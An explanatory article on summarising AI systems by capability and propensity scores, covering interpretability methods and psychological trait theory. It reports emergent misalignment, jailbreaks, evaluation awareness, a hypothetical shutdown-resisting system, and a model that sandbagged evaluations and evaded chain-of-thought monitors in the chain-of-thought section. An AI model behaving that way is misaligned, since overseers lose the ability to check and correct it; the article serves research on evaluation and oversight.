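# Behavioural profiles of AI systems: summarising internal state by capabilities and propensities

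## What is a behavioural profile of an AI system?

A behavioural profile is a short list of numbers that describes how an AI system acts. Some measure capabilities, or what the system can do, such as reasoning with quantities. Others measure propensities, or what it tends to do, such as taking risks or answering when it lacks the information. Psychologists describe people in much the same way. Nobody can list everything that goes on in a person's head, so psychologists use a few scores for abilities and personality traits to anticipate how the person will do at school or work. Researchers who evaluate AI have borrowed the idea for a similar reason. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them what the system will do next.

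### What the profile stands in for

The internal state of a system is everything inside it that, together with the input, determines its behaviour. It has three layers, which change at very different speeds.

The layer that changes most slowly is the weights. A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units ("neurons") connected to each other. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the weights during training whenever the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, so all users of one version get the same weights.

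Activations are the part of a model's internal state that changes fastest. A model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the neurons pass a new set of values, called activations, from layer to layer. The weights and the text so far determine these values, so they are not an independent part of the state. But the model processes each request through them, and researchers who want to look inside a running model usually examine them.

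The state of a deployed system also includes the conversation so far, stored notes, tools and standing instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates a model from a system on this basis. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, likewise counts prompts, databases and "scaffolding" (software around the model that helps it to plan and act) as parts of the system. An assistant with three months of somebody's email in its memory is in a different state from a fresh copy with identical weights.

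This outer layer can change a profile without any retraining. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, to make language models more or less averse to risk. For eleven of the twelve models in their results, the measured attitude to risk closely followed the instructed level, with a correlation of 0.90 or more. A profile therefore describes a system in a particular configuration. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out what providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) should do about large-scale risks, similarly says that one model can have many versions, with different tools or safeguards, and that comparing models means comparing single versions of them.

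### Behaviour, capability, propensity

A system's behaviour is its output in response to its input. A chatbot outputs text, and an agent, a system that pursues goals with the help of tools, can also take actions such as sending an email. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) represent behaviour as pairs of a context c and a response r, where the model draws r from a probability distribution p(r | c). They use probabilities because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. In their framework, a trait is a score that the researcher computes from a set of these pairs, without using information about the model's internals. One example is the percentage of truthful answers. A "character" is a list of such scores. They also ask for consistency, since a model that answered at random might look truthful by luck on one batch of questions.

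That is already close to a profile, but such a score depends on which questions the researcher asked, so Ward and colleagues tie a consistent character to a particular distribution of inputs. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, instead look for properties of the system itself. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are properties that consist in what a thing would do under stated conditions. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Similarly, a test result is only one manifestation of a capability. The paper defines a capability by how the chance of success varies with the demands of the task, and a propensity by how the chance of the behaviour varies with the incentives in the situation.

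A behavioural profile needs to include both capabilities and propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias. Its allocations will be unfair or wasteful, and testing its planning ability on cases where age and gender play no part would not reveal why.

A behavioural profile is a set of estimates of an AI system's positions on capability and propensity scales. The positions are estimates because they are based on a finite number of tests. People chose the scales and could have chosen others.

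### The idea in symbols

Take a system in internal state s and give it an input x. It responds with some output or action y, and since the response can vary from run to run, the full description of its behaviour is a set of probabilities:

p(y | x, s)

Anyone who knew this function for every x would know everything about how the system behaves in that state. Nobody does, because s is too large to interpret and there are far too many inputs to try. A profile replaces s with k numbers, θ = f(s), where k is small and each number is a position on one scale. The evaluator then predicts with

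p(y | x, θ)

Voudouris and colleagues use nearly the same expression, p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour of interest and π is the features of the situation that affect it. Their notation shows a second simplification, in that the evaluator summarises the input as well. For example, the evaluator might describe an arithmetic problem by its number of digits and number of steps, and leave out its exact wording.

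Here, calling the map f a "projection" means only that it is many-to-one, so many different states map to the same θ. Unlike a projection in linear algebra, f need not be linear. In practice, evaluators estimate θ from a system's answers to tests rather than computing f from the weights. This adds sampling error to the loss of information from the projection itself.

Discarding things is often harmless. If an engineer swaps two neurons in the same layer of a network, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes and the behaviour does not. A summary that ignores this difference loses nothing of interest. The harmful case is a pair of states s₁ and s₂ with the same profile, f(s₁) = f(s₂), that act differently on some input x:

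p(y | x, s₁) ≠ p(y | x, s₂)

For that x, the best prediction from the profile alone is an average over all the states that share that profile, weighted by how likely each state is. This average may not describe any of those states well.

A behavioural profile reduces a model's internal state to a few dozen numbers. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) offers 18 scales for capabilities, although two of these measure how unusual and how bulky a task is rather than any mental ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers 28 propensities, which brings the total to 46 numbers. The largest open models that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested have about 70 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, or about 1.5 billion for each number in the profile. If every quantity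 is stored in 16 bits, a common format, the parameters fill 1.12 trillion bits and the profile fills 736. The average profile must therefore cover an astronomical number of possible settings of the weights, though most of these would produce gibberish. This count leaves out memory and context.

The figure of 46 is the total from two catalogues of what an evaluator could measure. Romero and colleagues released their scales and test items but did not estimate any system's propensities.

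### Two office assistants

This invented example illustrates the loss. A firm tests two AI office assistants, A and B, that sort mail, book meetings and pay invoices. On a thousand test tasks, they succeed equally often and are equally careful to ask before spending money, so the evaluator gives them the same θ. But B also follows a rule that A lacks. If a supplier changes its bank details on a day when the manager who approves payments is away, B pays the invoice at once, while A waits for the manager. None of the test tasks combined those two circumstances, so θ does not reflect this difference.

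Suppose that in this situation, x*, A pays with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.99. Because A and B share a profile, p(pay | x*, θ) must be the same for both. If half of all assistants with this profile had the rule, the correct average would be 0.5, which is a poor prediction for both A and B. If one in a thousand had it, the average would be about 0.011, which is very close to A's probability but far from B's.

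Adding more scales to the profile would not help if the evaluator fills them in from the same thousand tasks, because those results do not distinguish A from B. Adding more tasks might help, but slowly. Suppose x* occurs once in every 10,000 tasks at the firm. A random sample of 1,000 of the firm's ordinary tasks would miss it about nine times out of ten, but an assistant that handles 500 tasks a day would encounter it roughly every twenty days.

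B's rule could be stored in any lasting part of its internal state. Training might have left it in the weights, or an earlier user might have left it as a note in the assistant's memory. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the general problem mathematically. An observer who has watched a system in only one domain may be unable to determine what it will do outside that domain, because more than one internal model fits everything observed. How common assistants like B are is a separate, empirical question, and the arithmetic above suggests how much the answer matters.

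### What people use profiles for

One use of a behavioural profile is to choose an AI system or decide which tasks to give it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each of several AI systems. Google's two Gemini 3 models had the highest estimates overall, but the systems' profiles had much the same shape. Language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) were among the strongest capabilities, and action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) were among the weakest. A buyer could probably pick the strongest of these systems from one overall figure, but a manager deciding which tasks to hand over needs the breakdown by capability.

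Profiles can also explain failures. Zhou and colleagues compared the results of one mid-sized open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that are all meant to test reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. On their scales, the model's quantitative reasoning ability is 4.5, which means it has an even chance of success on tasks that demand that level. A typical GSM8K question demands about 2, whereas OlymMATH Hard demands around 4 and sometimes 5 on several dimensions, so the much lower score on OlymMATH Hard is unsurprising. GPQA questions demand less reasoning than those in OlymMATH Easy but much more scientific knowledge, which Zhou and colleagues give as the reason for the model's lower score on GPQA.

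The same four percentages show why a leaderboard is a poor description of a system. A leaderboard ranks systems by an aggregate score, but here one model scores both 90.5 and 13.3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a score depends on the benchmark as well as the system. An ability estimate should stay the same when the test gets harder. A ranking also hides trade-offs. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that the top model may be more accurate than its rival but worse at judging its own certainty, or more fluent but easier to mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the performance of current systems as "jagged", strong on some tasks and weak on others that seem no harder to a person, and says that a single metric is unlikely to capture it.

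Anticipating harm is the use with the most at stake, and it requires knowing more than a system's capabilities. CeSIA gives the example of a system that can write malicious code but does so only when explicitly asked. A coding test would measure the ability but not the restraint. European regulation also draws this distinction. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU Code expects providers to consider a model's propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances, meaning what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, as well as its capabilities. The Code's glossary defines a "similar model" as one that a company assumes, from the information available to it, to be materially similar in capabilities, propensities and affordances. Anyone who had seen only the test results for A and B would classify them as similar models.

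## Why not examine the internal state directly?

The rule that makes office assistant B pay the invoice is somewhere in its internal state, so an evaluator might hope to find it there before the wrong combination of circumstances comes up at work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt this by studying the weights and activations of neural networks to work out how a network produces its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, defining understanding as knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. Nobody can yet predict a large language model's behaviour in this way. But researchers can read some narrower things from a model's internal state, and a few of these closely resemble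 entries in a behavioural profile.

### Obstacles

The most obvious difficulty is size. A person reading one parameter per second would need about 2,200 years to get through a 70-billion-parameter model. Computers can do the reading, but a person still has to make sense of the results. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes interpretability as laborious work for specialists, with methods largely limited to small or simplified models. Some of the studies below use large commercial models, but they look for particular things rather than trying to explain the whole network.

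Researchers can't simply label neurons one at a time because, as Sharkey and colleagues report, single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, have the same problem. Whole layers are too coarse a unit, and some features may span several of them. A common explanation for why neurons respond to several features is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. With two neurons, for example, three features could have the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value then changes with all three features, so nobody could tell what it represents by watching it alone. The patterns interfere with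 one another, but this does little harm if few features are active at once.

Even with a full list of B's features, including one for a change of bank details and one for an absent manager, researchers would still need to know what the later layers do when both are active. No established theory predicts the actions a representation will produce, and the mechanism may be unlike anything a person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a tool from the mathematics of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. *Unboxing the Black Box* adds that the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful to the network, which makes it hard to distinguish a true explanation from a merely plausible one.

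Activations also depend on the input. On any task that does not trigger the payment rule, B's activations may look just like A's. A researcher who recorded activations on all thousand test tasks could miss the rule for the same reason the evaluator did. If training put the rule in the weights, it is there regardless of the input, but weights are harder to interpret than activations.

The rule may not be in the network. If it is a note in B's memory, studying the weights will not find it. A note is easy to read, but it might be one of thousands of documents that the assistant can retrieve, some of them on other companies' servers. Its effect also depends on how the model responds to it.

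Finally, most evaluators cannot access the weights of the leading commercial systems because the developers keep them private. The work on trait directions described below mostly uses smaller models with published weights. The exceptions come from researchers with access to the private weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A firm choosing between two commercial assistants can test how both behave but cannot inspect their internal states.

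### How to find a direction for a trait

Many researchers look for something in the activations that rises and falls with a trait, rather than seeking a full explanation. At each layer, the activations for one token form a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A trait might correspond to a direction in that space. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which are directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure for finding them needs only a plain-language description of the trait as a starting point.

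Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, follow this procedure. They instruct a model to show a trait, then instruct it not to, and collect its responses to questions in both conditions. They average the activations h over the responses in each set and subtract:

v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without the trait)

This invented example uses three numbers instead of several thousand. If the averages are (2, 1, 0) for warm responses and (0, 1, 1) for cold ones, then v = (2, 0, −1). The second number becomes zero because it is the same in both averages. Ideally, subtracting also removes everything else the two sets have in common, such as their subject. To score a new response for warmth, a researcher multiplies its activations by v, number by number, and adds the products. An activation of (1, 3, 0) scores 2, and one of (0, 3, 1) scores −1.

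A high score might mean only that v represents something that tends to accompany warmth. Researchers therefore also test v by steering, which means replacing h with h + αv while the model generates a response, where α sets the strength. If the trait becomes stronger, v has a causal effect on it.

Zeng and colleagues tested steering on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They call a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 from it, and "steerable" if it starts lower and gains at least 10. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b, where another seven were natural and four resisted steering.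 Of 17 traits describing how a therapist behaves, a psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven desirable. Six of those seven were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's defaults follow the norms of its training.

One of the two models under test, gpt-oss-20b, also did the scoring, and Zeng and colleagues compared it with another judge on only three traits. The scale also stops at 100, which leaves natural traits less room to rise and partly explains their small gains. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the label on any one trait.

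### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same kind of averaging to whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 responses per role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the average activations varied most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The leading direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble an ordinary AI assistant. The roles' positions along this direction were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

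The other directions differed more across models and were harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues also found that the directions that distinguish roles accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat responses. Much of the rest probably reflects the response's topic and sentence structure.

The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays other roles. Steering models away from the Assistant end of this axis made them more willing to claim other identities, such as a human programmer with ten years of experience. Steering them towards it made them more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that told them to play a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time.

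Lu and colleagues also tried a milder intervention, which changes the activations only when they stray too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it. If the position is above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it up to τ. In the two models they tried, this reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on four benchmarks. They chose the best of many settings on these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

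Position on the axis predicts harmful behaviour only moderately well. Lu and colleagues had a model play a role for one turn, recorded its position, and then asked it a harmful question. They used 2,750 opening turns, each followed by 440 questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so a linear fit would account for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the role made a large difference. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Position on the axis, which is also a projection, loses this difference.

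A model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation. In simulated chats, requests for help with code kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell. A single reading therefore describes a model at one point in one conversation. To include the axis in a profile, an evaluator would need to measure how the model's position varies with the situation, which is also how the dispositional account treats propensities.

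### Features behind emergent misalignment

A researcher must name a trait before computing its persona vector. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, instead searched a large set of unlabelled directions to explain why narrow training can have broad effects. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on bad advice about a single subject, it began to give malicious answers on others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. One version, trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

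Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. This is one way to handle superposition, because a direction can isolate a feature that shares its neurons with others. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the fine-tuning, picked 1,000 directions that had become more active, and steered with each of them. The ten with the strongest effect made the original model misaligned when added, and made the misaligned versions behave better when subtracted. The strongest of these is usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

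Among the models they examined, the increase in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature also gave an early warning when they fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples and tested each one on 44 prompts. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

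So two models can have the same score on a behavioural test while an internal measurement differs between them. This difference does not prove that the 5% model would misbehave on some other prompt. The conditions were also favourable, because Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour they were looking for, could easily provoke it, and had a copy of the model from before a brief period of fine-tuning. An auditor who suspected nothing about B would have none of these advantages.

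### Concepts that a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for a different kind of content: concepts that the model could report if the conversation called for it. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here it records how much a small change in each activation at layer ℓ would change each activation in the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They average this table over a thousand prompts:

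J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's output step then converts the result into a ranked list of words. Because J is an average over many contexts, the list shows what the activation would tend to make the model output in general, not only what the model is about to output in this context.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the text the model was writing.

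They also tested whether these representations affect the model's answers. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the internal representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping the lens's own vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split a fuller representation of each concept into two parts. The part that the lens can express carried 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part worked in only 5%, even when they scaled the two changes to the same size.

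The part of the activations that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. The rest still affects behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the next word of a story set in the past, it used the correct tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. A model can therefore use information without holding it in a form it could readily report, and B might apply its payment rule in the same way. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Still, in some safety tests it showed words such as "fake", a sign of evaluation awareness (a system's recognition that it is being tested).

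### Chain of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's context, and it is easier to read than activations because it is in ordinary language. It can be revealing, as when Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for writing insecure code and the model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

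But a model can leave things out of its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this monitoring worked less well on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting significantly lower monitorability at most lengths of output.

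These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and it says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. A model can therefore behave better on average while its reasoning becomes harder to check. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

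The design of future models could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation before it writes anything. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

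### Are a profile's dimensions real inside the model?

If researchers can find a direction for sycophancy and steer the model with it, sycophancy may seem to be a real dimension of the model and not just a useful label. Some evidence supports this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed directions for four personas through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and found them informative both then and later. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical role directions in Gemma 2 27B before and after it was trained as an assistant. However, they fed both versions the same responses, written by the finished assistant, which may explain some of the similarity.

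The extraction method is not strong evidence by itself. Almost any two sets of responses have different average activations, so the subtraction returns a vector whatever label the researcher started with. Steering weeds out vectors that do nothing, but it may not single out one correct direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For small changes, steering with v alters the output by about αJv, where J is now the table of derivatives for a particular prompt. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

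J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as well as v. There are infinitely many such vectors, and behaviour alone cannot show which of them the model "really" uses. The proof depends on v₀ existing. J has far more rows than columns, one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each activation, so nothing guarantees an exact v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier evidence that large models have directions with almost no effect. The same v₀ would also have to work for every prompt, since J changes with the prompt.

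Venkatesh and Kurapath tested two small models on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector v₀ to v changed trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, where less than 0.2 conventionally counts as negligible. But v + v₀ still contains all of v, so this result is compatible with v being the part that matters. A second experiment challenges that explanation more. Vectors extracted by two different methods often pointed in quite different directions, yet the gaps in trait scores stayed below 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in one model, the two vectors even pointed partly in opposite directions. This would be striking if both vectors changed sentiment a good deal, but if steering at that strength hardly changed it, any two vectors would seem equivalent. The comparison therefore means little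 without knowing how far each vector moves the scores from their unsteered values.

Results are mixed for the Big Five, the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe human personality. In *PERSONA* (2026), trait scores rose steadily with the strength of steering, but the trait vectors were not independent. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports trait directions that were nearly perpendicular. However, steering worked much better in some contexts than in others, and an explicit description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode the steering. The paper suggests that a trait may occupy several dimensions, or that the relationship may not be linear.

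Traits can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two general traits at a time, in all 171 possible pairs. In some pairs of steerable traits, both traits rose much less than when each was steered alone. A single label can also cover several things. Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training data led to different patterns of misaligned behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature. The toxic persona feature, for instance, made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate.

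These results show that something inside the models varies with many of the traits people name, and that changing it changes behaviour. They do not show that each trait has its own mechanism, or that the divisions in a model's internal structure match an evaluator's scales. They also mostly concern character and manner, so they provide little evidence about capability scales such as quantitative reasoning.

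### Do evaluators need to know the mechanism?

Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring a disposition is "logically independent" of mechanistic interpretability. An evaluator can keep a system fixed, make maths problems gradually harder and find the level at which it starts to fail, without explaining the failure in terms of the system's internals. The evaluator needs evidence that difficulty causes the failure, but doesn't need to explain how. If this is right, a scale for measuring a disposition could be useful even if nothing inside the model corresponds neatly to it.

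Other researchers, including one at the UK's AI Security Institute, want evaluators to combine behavioural tests with explicit models of how a system makes decisions, because the same action can have different causes. A system that resists being shut down might have a goal it couldn't pursue once shut down, or it might have concluded that its operator would not really want the shutdown. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the system will do in other situations. Even calling an action misaligned rather than an honest mistake involves some assumption about what the system knew.

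A model of decision-making need not come from reading activations. Researchers could instead fit a statistical model to behaviour and then check it against new situations, which is compatible with what Voudouris and colleagues propose. Their proposal conflicts more sharply with the view of researchers who want evidence from inside the system as well. These researchers think behaviour is too weak a guide, because systems with different aims could act identically on almost every ordinary input.

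Evaluators can measure behaviour without knowing the mechanism, as Voudouris and colleagues argue, but they still have to decide which features of the situation to vary, and the same researchers acknowledge that there is no mature theory of which ones matter for AI systems. Nobody would have thought to test B with new bank details and an absent manager on the same day without some reason to suspect that combination. Internal evidence could provide that reason, even if it is too weak to establish what B will do. For example, if a researcher noticed unusual activity in B whenever an email mentioned the manager's holiday, the evaluator could test B on tasks that involve absences.

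## What does the idea of a trait in psychology offer?

For more than a century, psychologists have described people by their abilities, such as reasoning, and their traits, which are lasting tendencies such as sociability or honesty. Evaluators of AI systems now use many of the methods that psychologists first tried on schoolchildren and students. Psychologists argued for decades about how much the scores could predict.

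### Best performance and usual performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided tests into those of maximum performance and those of typical performance. A test of maximum performance, such as an arithmetic exam, measures how well people can do when they try their hardest. A test of typical performance measures what they ordinarily do, for example through a questionnaire about how often they check their work. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) draws on Cronbach's distinction to study the tests that employers use to choose staff. An employer hiring a van driver has reason to care about both kinds of performance, since someone can pass a driving test perfectly and still speed day to day.

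This distinction led to the one between capabilities and propensities. The two kinds of test need different conditions. In an exam, people should know what counts as a good answer and want to give it. The same knowledge can distort a questionnaire, because an applicant who knows that the employer values care can claim to be careful. Exams can also mislead, because a person who does not try looks less able than they are. AI evaluators can't assume effort either, since a model such as GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose.

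### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a method for explaining correlations among many measurements by a few underlying quantities, called factors. It began with Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, who compared children's results in school subjects with their ability to tell musical notes apart. At one boys' school he obtained these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
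|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen are positive, and they shrink fairly steadily towards the right and the bottom. A single factor would produce this pattern. Suppose that a boy's score on test i, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is

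scoreᵢ = aᵢg + uᵢ

where g is his position on a factor common to all the tests and uᵢ is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. The number aᵢ, called a loading, is how strongly the test depends on g. If the u's are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, aᵢaⱼ. In a modern fit, loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music come within about 0.06 of every entry in the table. Classics and French, for instance, should correlate at 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.84, and the table has 0.83. Six numbers do the work of fifteen.

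Spearman called the common factor general intelligence. He had data on only 33 boys at this school, and for pitch he used just the 22 who took music lessons. His corrections for measurement error were also large, and one raised a correlation to 1.04, although no true correlation can exceed 1. But other researchers kept finding that mental tests correlate positively, and thirty years later Louis Thurstone remarked that it was quite difficult to find a pair that did not.

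Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, allowed for any number of factors. With two, the correlation between tests i and j is aᵢ₁aⱼ₁ + aᵢ₂aⱼ₂, and each further factor adds another product. With enough factors, the sum can match any table of correlations exactly, but there may then be as many factors as tests, so the description is no simpler. Real correlations contain random error, so the analyst has to decide when the remaining mismatch is small enough to ignore.

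The analyst also has to choose the axes. Suppose a vocabulary test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 on two factors, and an arithmetic test has 0.8 and −0.2. Their correlation is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. Someone might call the first factor general ability and the second a leaning towards words over numbers. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to about 0.71 and 0.42 for vocabulary, and 0.42 and 0.71 for arithmetic. The factors now look like verbal ability and numerical ability, with each test drawing on both. The predicted correlation is still 0.60, so the data give no reason to prefer either description. Thurstone thought it as pointless to ask how many factors there "really" are, once one is enough, as to ask how many accelerations "really" move a particle. A physicist can represent the acceleration as one arrow or as three components, whichever is more convenient.

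### The Big Five

To apply factor analysis to personality, psychologists needed a list of things to measure, and they took theirs from the dictionary. Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, recounts that in 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found 17,953 English words for human traits. They cut the list to about 4,500 by removing temporary states ("frantic"), value judgements ("worthy") and words with little bearing on personality ("lean"). Earlier, Thurstone had asked each of 1,300 people to think of someone they knew well and underline the words that fitted that person in a list of 60 adjectives. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations between the adjectives.

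Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal also found five factors in 1961, as did many later studies. Psychologists now call them the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is broad and includes narrower traits, such as talkativeness within extraversion. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) compares them to the five classes of vertebrates, one of which includes both bats and whales.

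The choice of five traits is a compromise between covering more of the variation and keeping the list short. It also depends on which words the raters were given and on the raters themselves. If raters assume that friendly people are generous, they may underline both words for someone whose generosity they have never seen, and the words will correlate even if the traits don't. The real test of a trait is therefore whether it predicts what people do.

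### Mischel's challenge

In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel (1968) argued that traits were poor predictors of how people behave from one situation to another, drawing on forty years of disappointing results. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had studied children's honesty in 1928, and as Macmillan's *The Social-Cognitive Approach* describes, knowing whether a child would cheat on a test was almost no help in predicting whether the same child would steal money. A year later, Theodore Newcomb published records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much of the time each boy talked at table. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, reports that the average correlation between the boys' behaviour in one situation and another was about 0.14.

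Mischel claimed that a trait score seldom correlates with behaviour in a particular situation at more than about 0.30. At a correlation of 0.30, the trait would account for 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in what people do in that situation. He allowed that intelligence might be an exception, which suggests that the problem was worse for typical than for maximum performance.

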